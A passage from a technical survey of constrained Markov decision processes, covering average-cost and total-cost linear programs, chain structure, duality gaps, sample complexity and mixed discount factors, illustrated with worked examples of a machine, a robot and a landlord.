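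*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats goals as preferences between probability distributions over histories, and identifies five axioms under which a reward can express them. Preferences that respect a budget can violate two of these axioms. One is independence, which requires that a preference survive when both options are mixed with the same third option. The machine's operator prefers always slow to always fast because always fast exceeds the budget. If each is mixed equally with always slow, the first mixture still earns 1.00, while the second earns 1.19 at a cost of 0.155, which is within the budget, so the operator now prefers the second.

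Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse option be exactly as good as one in between. The optimal policy is better than always slow, which is better than always fast. But the optimal policy uses the whole budget, so mixing it with any amount of always fast gives an infeasible policy, which is worse than always slow.

Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether one accepts the axioms as requirements on any sensible goal. A defender can reply that each breakdown does a definite amount of harm, and that the operator should penalize each breakdown by that amount and drop the budget. This reply does not apply to a regulator who limits the failure rate of a whole fleet, because whether one more breakdown is acceptable then depends on how often the other machines fail.

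Szepesvári's negative result applies only to ordinary processes with the same states and actions, and a larger state can change the conclusion. If the state includes the operator's remaining cost target, a deterministic schedule is optimal for the machine at γ = 0.9, and a reward of +1 for following that schedule is enough to single it out. But at γ = 0.5 with a total budget of 0.22, the operator has to randomize even with the full history, so no reward based on histories can single out the optimal behaviour. Here too, a random gauge reading in the state can replace the operator's own randomization.

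Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method also enlarges the state, and it trains the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward for each multiplier. But training holds the multiplier fixed, so the policy does not learn to anticipate how its costs will change the multiplier. The budget holds because a separate rule keeps adjusting the reward during execution.

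## Average-cost constraints and the structure of the chain

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method keeps costs within budget only on average over an endless run. Operators of many systems want to limit a long-run average anyway. Communication networks, queues and highways run with no planned end, and their limits are usually rates, such as transmissions per second or the share of roads in bad condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps would carry 65% of the total weight, which is poorly suited to a network that runs for years. Discounting fits better when the process may end at any step, or when later care cannot make up for early harm.

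The long-run average reward of a policy π is

R̄(π) = lim (1/T) · E[ r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) ] as T → ∞,

and the average cost C̄ᵢ(π) has the same formula with cᵢ in place of r. The constrained problem is to maximize R̄(π) subject to C̄ᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every budget i.

These limits always exist for a stationary policy in a finite process, but they may not exist for a history-dependent one. For example, if an operator alternates between slow and fast running in periods that are each ten times as long as the last, the averages never settle. A cautious definition then uses the lowest level to which the average reward keeps returning and the highest level to which each average cost keeps returning. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, uses the lowest level for costs too. With two budgets, a policy that exceeds each in turn, in ever longer periods, can then count as feasible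 for both.

### The linear program for long-run averages

Over any number of steps T, a process enters a state as often as it leaves it, give or take one. Dividing by T makes this difference negligible, so the long-run shares satisfy

x(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′,

Σ x(s, a) = 1,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a.

The initial distribution μ no longer appears in the flow equations. Their sum no longer implies that the shares add up to one, so the program includes this as a separate condition. One flow equation now follows from the others, so together with the sum condition there are |S| independent equations, as in the discounted program. This is why Ross's bound on randomization for averages has the same form as the discounted one. The reward and the budget constraints are the same linear functions of x as before.

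For the machine, the equations reduce to

x(Running, slow) + 1.5 · x(Running, fast) = 1, with x(Stopped) = 0.5 · x(Running, fast).

The average reward is 1 + 0.5 · x(Running, fast) and the average cost is 0.5 · x(Running, fast). A budget of 0.18 therefore gives the shares found earlier: 0.36 for fast running, 0.46 for slow running and 0.18 for Stopped. The reward is 1.18 and the multiplier is 1.

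The dual program again supplies a proof of optimality. It minimizes g + Σ λᵢbᵢ subject to

g + h(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ λᵢcᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) for every s and a,

with λᵢ ≥ 0. The number g is an average reward after penalties, and h(s), the bias, measures the one-off advantage of starting in state s. For the machine, take λ = 1, g = 1, h(Running) = 0 and h(Stopped) = −2. All three inequalities then hold with equality, and the bound is 1 + 0.18 = 1.18. A machine that starts in Stopped falls behind by 2, because it misses one step of earning 1 and incurs a cost of 1, but its long-run average is the same.

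The best average reward at budget b is 1 + b for b up to 1/3 and 4/3 for larger b. The corner-to-corner method of Luo and Pappas traces such trade-off curves without a wasteful search over multipliers. In their sensor example, when 30% of transmissions get through, a single threshold policy is best for every multiplier between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying many values in that range would keep finding the same policy. The full curve also helps when costs are not proportional to use. When Luo and Pappas add an S-shaped penalty for transmitting too often, the best policy lies between two corners, so the sensor has to randomize even without a budget.

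### From discounted to average

With discount factor γ, the machine's second flow equation is x(Stopped) = 0.5γ · x(Running, fast). If the normalized budget stays at 0.18, the share of fast running is 0.36/γ and the share of slow running is 0.82 − 0.36/γ. The best reward is therefore

0.82 − 0.36/γ + 2 · 0.36/γ = 0.82 + 0.36/γ,

as long as γ is at least 0.44, below which the operator can always run fast. The multiplier is 2/γ − 1.

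| Discount factor | Share of fast running | Best reward | Multiplier | Probability of fast at each visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 1.220 | 1.222 | 0.488 |
| 0.99 | 0.364 | 1.184 | 1.020 | 0.443 |
| 0.999 | 0.360 | 1.180 | 1.002 | 0.439 |
| Long-run average | 0.360 | 1.180 | 1 | 0.439 |

Discounting makes fast running look better because a breakdown comes one step after the fast step that causes it, and so counts slightly less. The comparison holds the normalized budget fixed, so the total discounted budget grows from 1.8 at γ = 0.9 to 18 at γ = 0.99. Holding the total at 1.8 instead would shrink the normalized budget toward zero as γ approaches 1 and push the operator toward always running slow.

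In any finite process, the normalized discounted totals of a stationary policy approach its long-run averages as γ tends to 1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) bounds the difference by (1 − γ)H, where H is the gap between the highest and lowest bias. If some policy keeps every average cost strictly below its budget, the optimal values also converge, because mixing in a little of that policy offsets the small changes in cost.

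The limit can fail when the constraint has no slack. Suppose the machine starts in Stopped and the budget is 0. Always running slow then has an average cost of 0, because the cost of a single stop averages to 0 over an infinite run. But every discounted problem is infeasible, because the first step alone adds 1 − γ to the normalized cost.

### Unichain, weakly communicating and multichain models

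Long-run shares of time depend on which recurrent class the process enters. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves after entering, and in which it keeps returning to every state. States outside the recurrent classes are called transient, and the process eventually leaves them for good.

The machine is unichain because Stopped always leads back to Running, so every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class. This class contains only Running if the operator always runs slow, and both states if the operator always runs fast. Luo and Pappas prove that in a unichain model the solutions of the average flow equations are exactly the occupancy measures, whatever the starting state.

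In a weakly communicating model, the agent can move between any two states except those that are transient under every policy. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, use a two-state example that can be pictured as a robot with two workstations, Left and Right. At each station, the robot can work, which keeps it there for the next step, or travel to the other station. The model is therefore weakly communicating, but a policy of working at both stations has two recurrent classes, because the robot stays wherever it starts.

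Sun and Pappas find the same structure in their sensor network. If a scheduler never sends updates about a source, the receiver's estimate of that source stays at its first value, so each possible value belongs to a different recurrent class, although another scheduler could still change the estimate.

A model is multichain if some deterministic policy has more than one recurrent class. The robot's model is both multichain and weakly communicating. Every unichain model is also weakly communicating. Models that are multichain but not weakly communicating contain something irreversible. The simplest example has two states, Good and Bad, with no way out of either.

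The unichain condition is awkward to rely on in practice because checking it is computationally hard, according to a 2007 result by Tsitsiklis that Kallenberg cites. By contrast, Kallenberg notes that it is easy to check whether all states can reach one another.

The condition also affects how one turns a solution of the linear program into a policy. In a unichain model, one can choose any action in states with zero weight, because the process ends up in the same recurrent class regardless. In one of Kallenberg's examples, an agent can stay in any of three states, earning 2, 3 or 4 per step respectively, or move to a neighbouring state. The program gives the third state all the weight and does not determine the actions in the other two. If the agent starts in the first state and the action chosen there is to stay, it earns 2 per step forever instead of 4. To avoid this, one can work backwards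 from the third state, choosing in each other state an action that can bring the agent closer to it.

### When the start affects the long run

Suppose that Good earns 1 per step and Bad earns 0, and that the process starts in Good with probability 0.3. There are no decisions to make, and the expected average reward is 0.3. But the flow equations reduce to x(Good) = x(Good) and x(Bad) = x(Bad), so putting all the weight on Good is feasible, and the linear program's optimal value is 1.

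Denardo and Fox (1968) proposed a program with a second set of variables, y(s, a) ≥ 0, and one more equation for each state:

x(s′) + y(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) y(s, a) = μ(s′),

where y(s′) is the sum of y(s′, a) over the actions. In Good, the two terms in y cancel, which leaves x(Good) = 0.3 as it should be. In a transient state, x is zero and y(s, a) can be the expected number of times the agent takes action a there. The new equations thus carry the starting probabilities through the transient states to the recurrent classes. Adding them up over all states also shows that the shares x sum to one.

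The same equations come out of the discounted program if one takes the limit carefully. For a fixed stationary policy, write the discounted shares as x + (1 − γ)z, plus terms that shrink faster than 1 − γ. Substitute this into the discounted flow equations. The terms without a factor 1 − γ give the average flow equations for x. The terms with exactly one such factor give

x(s′) + z(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) z(s, a) = μ(s′),

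which is the extra equation with z in place of y. Some entries of z may be negative, but only where x is positive, and adding a large enough multiple of x to z removes them without affecting the equation. Setting γ = 1 in the discounted program from the beginning discards these terms, and the starting distribution with them.

*Singularly perturbed linear programs* (2016) describes the discounted program as relatively straightforward, but reports that a single program that completely solved the multichain case took nearly two decades. Denardo and Fox's program gave the optimal value, but extracting an optimal policy took several more steps. In 1979, Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg showed how to read a deterministic policy directly from the program's solution. They then solved the constrained problem in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984). According to Altman and Spieksma's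 *The Linear Program approach in multi-chain Markov Decision Process revisited* (1995), the only available methods for several constraints were based on linear programming. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre describe a similar difficulty in obtaining an optimal policy for general state spaces, where the basic program may yield a policy that is optimal only from some starting states.

With constraints, the optimal policy may have to change over time. Kallenberg gives an example with three states, here called A, B and C, where the process starts in each with probability 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16 respectively. From A, the agent moves to B or C. It cannot leave B. From C, it can stay or move to B. Each step in B gives a reward of 1, and the agent may spend at most half its time there in expectation.

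A stationary policy that sometimes leaves C will sooner or later do so, and then the process is in B for good. Its long-run share of time in B is 1, twice the limit. A stationary policy that never leaves C can at most send the process from A to B, for a reward of 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The optimum is 1/2. To reach it, the agent moves from A to B, leaves C with probability 1/9 at the first step, and never leaves C after that:

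7/16 + 1/9 · 9/16 = 1/2.

With discounting, this problem appears only in the limit. For any γ close to 1, some stationary policy is optimal. It leaves C with a probability of about (1 − γ)/8 at each step, which is low enough for the process to spend the right share of discounted time in B. As γ tends to 1, this probability tends to zero and the best reward tends to 1/2, the optimal average reward. But the limiting policy never leaves C, so it earns only 7/16 and is not optimal.

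Hordijk and Kallenberg's algorithm splits the optimal shares into a mixture of deterministic policies, then computes the action probabilities that reproduce the mixture at every step. Kallenberg calls it unattractive in practice because it requires so much calculation. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives a simpler form of solution, in which the agent follows one stationary policy and switches to another at a random time.

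Even when a stationary policy is optimal, an optimal solution of the program may translate into a stationary policy that is not. If the limit on B in the example is 1/4, one optimal solution translates into a stationary policy that earns only 3/16. That solution uses y to move a little probability from C to B early on and x to keep the process in C afterwards, and a stationary policy cannot do both. The stationary policy that moves from A to B with probability 1/4 and never leaves C earns the full 1/4. Kallenberg finds optimal stationary policies by keeping x and looking for another y that uses the same action proportions as x wherever both are positive.

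With several recurrent classes, the long-run shares of a deterministic policy also need not be a corner of the set of achievable shares, although every corner still belongs to a deterministic policy. In another of Kallenberg's examples, the shares of one deterministic policy lie halfway between those of two others. Luo and Pappas's rule for finding neighbouring corners therefore does not carry over as it stands.

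### Strong duality for weakly communicating models

Weakly communicating models lie between these cases. The starting state does not limit what the agent can achieve in the long run, but an optimal stationary policy may not exist. Suppose the robot with two stations earns 1 for each step of work at Right and must spend at least half its steps working at Left. This requirement is a cost constraint in which every step not spent working at Left costs 1 and the average cost may be at most 1/2.

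Let the robot leave Left with probability ε and Right with probability ε/(1 − 2ε) at each step. It then works at Left exactly half the time and earns

1/2 − ε/(1 − ε),

which is 0.389 for ε = 0.1 and 0.490 for ε = 0.01. The reward gets as close to 1/2 as one likes, but no stationary policy reaches it, because every trip takes a step away from work and a robot that stops travelling is stuck at one station. With memory, the robot can make each visit longer than the last, so that the share of time it spends travelling tends to zero. It can also toss a coin at the start and settle at one station for good, which meets the budget only on average over runs.

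In this example, the polytope defined by the flow equations is a triangle whose corners correspond to always working at Left, always working at Right and always travelling. Stationary policies can reach every point of the triangle except those strictly between the first two corners, and the optimum is the midpoint between those corners. The set of reachable occupancy measures is therefore not convex, so the usual proof of a zero duality gap does not apply to stationary policies.

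Yu and colleagues prove that the gap is zero all the same. Their theorem covers every finite weakly communicating model with one budget that some stationary policy can meet, and it does not need Slater's condition. The proof compares stationary policies with the whole polytope in three steps:

- Any point in the interior of the polytope uses every action that can have a positive long-run share. The corresponding stationary policy therefore has a single recurrent class and reaches that point. Some stationary policy also reaches every corner, by steering the process into the right class.
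- For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is linear and so is highest at a corner. The dual function is thus the same for stationary policies as for the whole polytope.
- If some interior point leaves part of the budget unused, moving slightly from the linear program's optimum toward it gives points that stationary policies reach, with almost the same reward. If no interior point does, the feasible points form a face of the polytope, and the best of them is a corner.

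Since the linear program itself has no duality gap, neither does the problem over stationary policies.

The restriction to one budget matters. If the robot starts at Left and a second budget limits its long-run share of time spent travelling to zero, the only feasible stationary policy is to work at Left for ever, which earns 0. The dual bound is still 1/2, because the midpoint of the missing edge involves no travelling, so the gap is 1/2. If some policy satisfies every budget with strict inequality, the interior argument applies again and there is no gap.

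Yu and colleagues describe the multichain case as unclear, but Kallenberg's example with states A, B and C shows that their theorem does not extend to it. The best stationary policy earns 7/16 and the dual bound is 1/2, which leaves a gap of 1/16 even though the agent can stay well below the limit. Yu and colleagues assume a fixed starting state, but adding one that leads to A, B and C with the given probabilities does not change the result. If the agent may also use policies that change over time, Hordijk and Kallenberg's linear program describes the problem exactly and the gap is again zero.

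### How many samples a learner needs

The structure of the chain also affects how hard it is to learn a good policy when the transition probabilities are unknown. Wei and colleagues assume that the learner has a simulator, which returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. They count the samples needed to find, with high probability, a mixture policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Rewards and costs in their setup lie between 0 and 1, so the machine's rewards must be halved.

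| Quantity | Meaning | Value for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| S and A | Numbers of states and of actions | 2 and 2 |
| H | Most that the starting state can change the bias of reward or cost, under any deterministic policy | 1 |
| B | Longest expected time to reach a recurrent state, under any deterministic policy | 1 |
| ζ | Part of the budget that the lowest-cost policy leaves unused | 0.18 |
| ε | Allowed error | Chosen by the user |

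Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

SA(B + H)/ε²

samples if the policy may exceed the budget by ε, and

SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²)

if it must stay within the budget. Both bounds rest on an assumption about how much discounted values vary from one step to the next.

For the machine, 1/ζ² is about 31, so ruling out any overrun multiplies the bound by 31. To allow for estimation errors, the algorithm uses a slightly tighter budget. The multiplier can be as large as order 1/ζ, so tightening the budget by more than order εζ could reduce the reward by more than ε. The learner must therefore estimate costs to within order εζ instead of ε, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy.

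Lower bounds show that much of this is unavoidable. Any method that stays strictly within the budget needs at least order SAH/(ε²ζ²) samples on some weakly communicating models. In the models that prove this, the process leaves certain states with probability of order 1/H, so it stays in them for about H steps at a time. Changing one such probability by order εζ/H changes which policies are good enough. Detecting this change takes order H/(ε²ζ²) samples, and the change could be in any of about SA places. For general models, Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound of order SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²). It matches the upper bound but applies only to methods that divide their samples evenly among the state-action pairs.

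These bounds suggest why long-run averages can be harder to learn than discounted totals. With discounting, whoever formulates the problem sets the time scale by choosing γ, but for averages it depends on H and B, which are properties of the unknown process and can be arbitrarily large for a given number of states. If repairing the machine took 100 steps on average instead of one, H and B would both rise from 1 to 100, and the required number of samples would rise a hundredfold. The learner also has to know bounds on H and B in advance. Wei and colleagues' algorithm uses these bounds to choose a discounted problem close enough to the average one. For the looser guarantee with ε = 0.01, it uses a discount factor of 0.9997 for the original machine and 0.999997 for the one with slow repairs.

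Without a simulator, the agent has to learn while it acts. Its performance is usually measured by regret, the gap between its total reward over T steps and the optimum. For weakly communicating models whose transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features, Yu and colleagues use their duality theorem to prove that both the regret and the total overrun grow no faster than order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was T^(3/4). Halving the bound on the average loss per step now takes 8 times as many steps instead of 16. Without a budget, it takes only 4 times as many, because some algorithms achieve regret of order √T. Yu and colleagues' method divides the run into episodes and updates the multiplier once per episode, and they attribute the slower rate to the error from these updates, which grows with the length of the episodes.

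## Total-cost problems and costs with different discount factors

Long-run averages suit systems that run without end, but many tasks finish: a robot delivers a parcel, a landlord sells a house, a factory fills an order. The natural limit is then on the total damage before the end, with every step counting equally:

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … ],

and C(π) has the same formula with c in place of r. The process ends by entering a terminal state, which it never leaves and where there are no rewards or costs. The problem is still to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

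Suppose the machine's operator has one order to fill as quickly as possible, so every step before completion has a reward of −1. Slow running completes the order with probability 0.1 per step. Fast running completes it with probability 0.2 but stops the machine with probability 0.4. A stop lasts one step, and the budget allows one stop in expectation. Let y(slow), y(fast) and y(Stopped) be the expected numbers of steps of each kind. Counting the start as one entry into Running, the flow equations are

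y(slow) + y(fast) = 1 + 0.9 · y(slow) + 0.4 · y(fast) + y(Stopped),

y(Stopped) = 0.4 · y(fast).

The balance equations reduce to 0.1 · y(slow) + 0.2 · y(fast) = 1. Always running slow takes 10 steps on average and causes no stops, while always running fast takes an average of 7 steps and causes an average of 2 stops. With a budget of one stop on average, the best solution averages 5 slow steps and 2.5 fast ones. To achieve this, the operator runs fast with probability 1/3 at each step in Running, and finishes in 8.5 steps on average.

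The entries of y add up to the expected length of a run, which here is 10, 7 or 8.5 depending on the policy. No fixed factor therefore turns y into shares that add up to one for every policy, so the entries of occupancy measures for total costs are expected numbers of visits.

Discounting is the special case in which the process ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. The expected length of the process is then 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, and dividing the expected visit counts by this length gives the normalized shares.

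### What can go wrong without discounting

Stationary policies may not be optimal when some policies never end the process. Suppose an agent can wait or leave. Leaving ends the process with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, waiting has neither, and the budget for expected total cost is 1/2. The agent can toss a fair coin at the start and either leave at once or wait forever, which gives an expected reward of 1/2 and meets the budget. A stationary policy that leaves with any positive probability at each step will eventually leave with probability 1, so its expected total cost is 1. The only feasible stationary policy is therefore to wait forever, which earns 0.

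Under the coin toss, the expected number of waits is infinite. The flow equation,

y(wait) + y(leave) = 1 + y(wait),

then has infinity on both sides and no longer determines y(leave). If the linear program allows infinite entries, it accepts any number of departures. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove in their 2024 paper that this problem affects only infinite occupancy measures, since every finite one belongs to a stationary policy. They also show that mixtures of deterministic policies can fall short. An agent who leaves with probability 1/2 at each step takes two steps on average, but the deterministic policies take one step or never finish, so no mixture of them has an expected length of two.

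Another failure is a phantom cycle, a circulation that no policy produces. Take three states, A, B and C. The process starts in A and ends after one step. B leads to C and C leads back to B. A step in B earns 1, a step in C costs 1, and the budget is 5. The process never reaches B or C, so the true reward is 0. But the flow equations are

y(A) = 1, y(B) = y(C), y(C) = y(B),

and they allow y(B) = y(C) = K for any K ≥ 0. The linear program selects K = 5 and reports a reward of 5. With discounting, y(B) would have to equal γ² · y(B), so the cycle disappears.

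*Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that if every policy ends the process in finite expected time, a finite solution of the flow equations can differ from an occupancy measure only by a circulation. The ratios of any finite solution y define a stationary policy. Substituting the flow equations into themselves t times splits y into that policy's expected visits during the first t steps and a remainder. As t grows, the expected visits approach the policy's full occupancy measure, and the remainder approaches a circulation.

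Any multiple of a circulation can be added to a solution, so phantoms exist exactly when the set of solutions is unbounded. One can test for this in a finite model by maximizing the sum of all entries of y. The paper also shows that no policy enters the states of a circulation, so deleting unreachable states from a finite model removes every phantom.

With infinitely many states, the linear program can have a phantom solution, one that no policy produces, even without a cycle. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) give an example in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, where the states are the integers. The process starts in state 0 and stays there. From any other state i it would move to i + 1, except that −1 leads to 1. A flow of one unit through all the nonzero states satisfies every equation of the linear program, although the process never visits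 those states. If each state i > 0 has a reward and a cost of 2⁻ⁱ, and the budget is 1, the linear program's optimal value is 1, while the actual reward is 0.

Finally, a total may be undefined. One can picture another of Dufour and Piunovskiy's examples as a lottery in which ticket k costs 2¹⁻ᵏ and wins a prize of 1 with probability 2¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, … The player must buy a ticket at every turn. Under any stationary policy, the expected spending and the expected winnings are both infinite, so the total, which is their difference, is undefined. A player who buys ticket 1, then ticket 2, and so on spends 2 and wins 2 on average, for a total of 0. If the player is also allowed not to play, then never playing is a stationary policy with the same total.

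### Conditions that restore the theory

Most authors avoid these problems by requiring the process to end. The main conditions are:

| Condition | Requirement | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | Under every policy, the expected number of visits to each non-terminal state is finite | A linear program gives the optimal value and a stationary policy for countably many states |
| Absorbing | Under every policy, the expected number of steps is finite | Every policy has a stationary equivalent |
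| Uniformly absorbing | The expected number of steps after step n tends to zero at a common rate for all policies | With compact action sets and continuous transitions, the set of occupancy measures is compact |
| Uniform Lyapunov function | A function of the state bounds the expected number of remaining steps | The model is uniformly absorbing from each single starting state |

In a finite model without unreachable states, each of the four conditions holds exactly when every deterministic policy eventually ends the process. The conditions differ in infinite models. For example, a process that moves through states 1, 2, 3 and so on forever visits each state once, so it is transient but not absorbing.

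Altman's 1996 paper on total costs develops the linear program over expected visits. Altman's 1998 paper gives the dual program discussed earlier and another program that computes optimal mixtures of deterministic policies.

A uniform Lyapunov function V satisfies

V(s) ≥ 1 + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

where the sum leaves out the terminal state. For the machine with one order, V(Running) = 10 and V(Stopped) = 11 work. Slow running gives 1 + 0.9 · 10 = 10, and fast running gives 1 + 0.4 · 10 + 0.4 · 11 = 9.4. The full definition also requires continuity in the action and that the expected value of V over unfinished runs tends to zero.

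Piunovskiy and Zhang, in *On the continuity of the projection mapping*, warn that a Lyapunov function does not guarantee a finite expected length for every initial distribution. In their example, a process in state k ends with probability 2⁻ᵏ at each step and otherwise stays in k. Its expected length from state k is 2ᵏ, and V(k) = 2ᵏ is a valid Lyapunov function. But if the process starts in state k with probability 0.4 · 0.6ᵏ⁻¹, its expected length is infinite, because 2ᵏ grows faster than these probabilities shrink.

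To see why the common rate matters, consider an agent that starts at level 0. At level n, it can either continue, which ends the process with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to level n + 1, or take a detour that lasts 2ⁿ steps and then ends the process. The agent reaches level n with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so detours add at most one expected step, and no policy takes more than three steps on average. The model is therefore absorbing, but it is not uniformly absorbing, because for any time t, if the agent continues until a level n ≥ t and then takes the detour, the expected number of steps after t is at least one.

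If each step of a detour at level n earns 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, then planning to take that detour also earns 1 − 2⁻ⁿ in expectation. Planning for a higher level always earns more, but never taking a detour earns 0, so no policy is optimal. Each state has only two actions, so the model meets the compactness and continuity conditions that sufficed with discounting. Piunovskiy and Zhang use their own counterexample to correct a lemma in which Feinberg and Rothblum claimed that, under those conditions, every absorbing model has a compact set of occupancy measures. The 2023 *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* proves that, when transitions are continuous in the action in a suitably strong sense, the set is compact if and only if the model is uniformly absorbing.

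Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved in 2025 that, in uniformly absorbing models, the chattering policies of order n + 1 described earlier can match any policy's n expected totals.

### Doing without guaranteed stopping

Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy (2012) require neither a transient nor an absorbing model. They assume instead that all costs at every step are nonnegative, including the cost to be minimized, so in the convention used here no reward is positive. Under continuity conditions, an optimal stationary policy then exists if the linear program has a solution with finite cost. The circulation in a phantom cannot lower any cost, so removing it leaves the occupancy measure of a stationary policy that is at least as good.

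Dufour and Piunovskiy extend the result to rewards and costs of either sign. They assume that the linear program has a finite optimal value for each objective taken alone, without budgets. Under this assumption, removing a circulation cannot make any total worse. If it did, adding the circulation repeatedly would improve that total without limit.

Their main application concerns a landlord who is selling a house and receives one offer a month. Offers range from £100,000 to £200,000 in steps of £20,000. They start at £100,000 and move by at most one step a month. The landlord cannot sell while a tenant lives there. An empty house costs £500 a month, and a tenant brings in a net £500 a month. The expected time to sell must be at most 24 months, and the expected net upkeep at most £10,000.

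Under the best policy, the landlord sells for £167,100 on average and uses up both budgets. The landlord accepts £180,000 or more, accepts £160,000 with probability 0.31, and waits at £120,000 and £140,000. At £100,000, the landlord looks for a tenant with probability 0.82 and otherwise waits. The policy randomizes in two states, which the counting bound allows because there are two budgets.

This model is not absorbing, since the landlord can refuse every offer. Dufour and Piunovskiy say their condition holds because the price alone cannot exceed £200,000. But their program allows infinite entries, and if the number of months of waiting is infinite, any number of sales satisfies the flow equations, as in the wait-or-leave example. The solution is still correct because the 24-month limit rules out infinite waiting. They note that the condition fails if tenants arrive faster than they leave,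 because letting the house for ever would then bring unlimited profit.

### A fixed number of steps

If the process always ends after H steps, none of these problems can arise. But the best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the time step has to become part of the state. Write yₜ(s, a) for the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t. The flow equations are

y₀(s) = μ(s) and yₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) yₜ(s, a),

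where yₜ(s) is the sum of yₜ(s, a) over the actions. The linear program has H · |S| · |A| unknowns, and its solution gives a Markov policy.

Suppose the original machine runs for three steps without discounting, with a budget of 0.2 expected stops. Running fast at the last step adds no stops, because any breakdown comes after the end. At the second step, running fast earns 1 more immediately but loses an expected 1 at the last step, so it adds expected stops without raising the total reward. At the first step, running fast adds 0.5 to both the total reward and the expected number of stops. The optimal policy therefore runs fast with probability 0.4 at the first step, slow at the second and fast at the third, for a total reward of 4.2. A stationary policy must use the same probability at every step, which the budget limits to 0.211, and it earns only 3.39. The same problem arises with per-episode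 budgets in reinforcement learning benchmarks if the policy does not know how much time is left.

### Reward and cost with different discount factors

Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, give economic reasons for using several discount factors. Interest rates determine how much future money is worth, while the cost of a component may fall at a different rate as production improves. They add that although a single discount factor can represent a random lifetime, a model with several factors cannot, in general, be interpreted as a process with several time scales.

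Suppose the machine's owner discounts rewards by 0.9, but a regulator discounts stops by 0.99. The normalized budget is still 0.18, which now corresponds to a total discounted cost of 18 stops. A single occupancy measure no longer determines both the total reward and the total cost. For example, one policy runs fast with probability 0.488 at every visit, and another runs slow for five steps, tosses a coin at the sixth and then always runs fast. The two policies have the same occupancy measure at 0.9, but their normalized costs at 0.99 are 0.194 and 0.314, respectively.

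The best stationary policy within the regulator's budget runs fast with probability 0.443 and earns 1.203. But running fast for the first 77 steps and slow from then on earns 1.379, almost exactly the maximum without any budget, at a total discounted cost of 17.9. After the first 77 steps, rewards hardly count for the owner, but stops still count for the regulator.

When the reward is discounted by 0.9 and the cost by 0.99, the Lagrangian for a fixed multiplier λ sums 0.9ᵗ · r − λ · 0.99ᵗ · c over time, apart from constant factors. The weight of the reward relative to the cost is multiplied by about 0.909 at each step, so the Lagrangian problem is not an ordinary Markov decision process on the original states. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) shows that, even without budgets, a finite model may have no near-optimal stationary policy when its objective adds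 rewards with different discount factors.

The remedy is again to add time to the state. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) gives a construction that uses the largest discount factor throughout and multiplies each other reward at step t by the t-th power of the ratio of its own factor to the largest. Some deterministic Markov policy then maximizes the Lagrangian. In a finite model, the criterion with the largest factor eventually outweighs the others, which then only break ties, so some optimal policy is stationary after finitely many steps.

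*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) proves that if any policy satisfies the budgets, some optimal policy has the form already described for a single discount factor. That policy is deterministic and stationary from some step onward, and randomizing before then adds at most one action per budget.

Adding time to the state makes the number of states infinite, but distant steps have little weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the steps after the first 459 carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a linear program with about 1,400 unknowns approximates the machine's problem. The 1995 paper gives an approximate method based on linear programming. For one objective and one constraint with different discount factors, *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for computing an optimal policy.

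If the reward is discounted but the budget limits a long-run average, an optimal policy may not exist. The operator can run fast for any finite time without affecting the long-run average number of stops, so a longer fast period is always better. But running fast forever exceeds the budget of 0.18.

### Finding a stationary policy becomes hard

An operator might still want a stationary policy because it doesn't require keeping track of time. Feinberg's *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard when there are several discount factors, even if randomized policies are allowed. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a version of this result for feasibility alone, with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with a different discount factor.

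A short argument shows that two budgets are enough. Take the earlier graph with N vertices, where the process starts at A and each departure from A counts 1. Let T be the number of steps until the first return to A, with T infinite if there is none. A stationary policy begins afresh at each return, so the discounted number of departures satisfies D = 1 + E[γᵀ] · D, which gives

D = 1/(1 − E[γᵀ]).

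The constraints require D to be at least 1/(1 − 2⁻ᴺ) for γ = 1/2 and at most 1/(1 − 4⁻ᴺ) for γ = 1/4. With u = 2⁻ᵀ, this means that E[u] ≥ 2⁻ᴺ and E[u²] ≤ 4⁻ᴺ. Hence E[u²] ≤ (E[u])², so the variance of u is zero and T always equals N. If the route could pass through any vertex twice before returning to A, the policy would sometimes repeat that loop and return later, so T would vary. The route therefore visits N different vertices and is a Hamiltonian cycle. Conversely, following a Hamiltonian cycle meets both constraints with equality.

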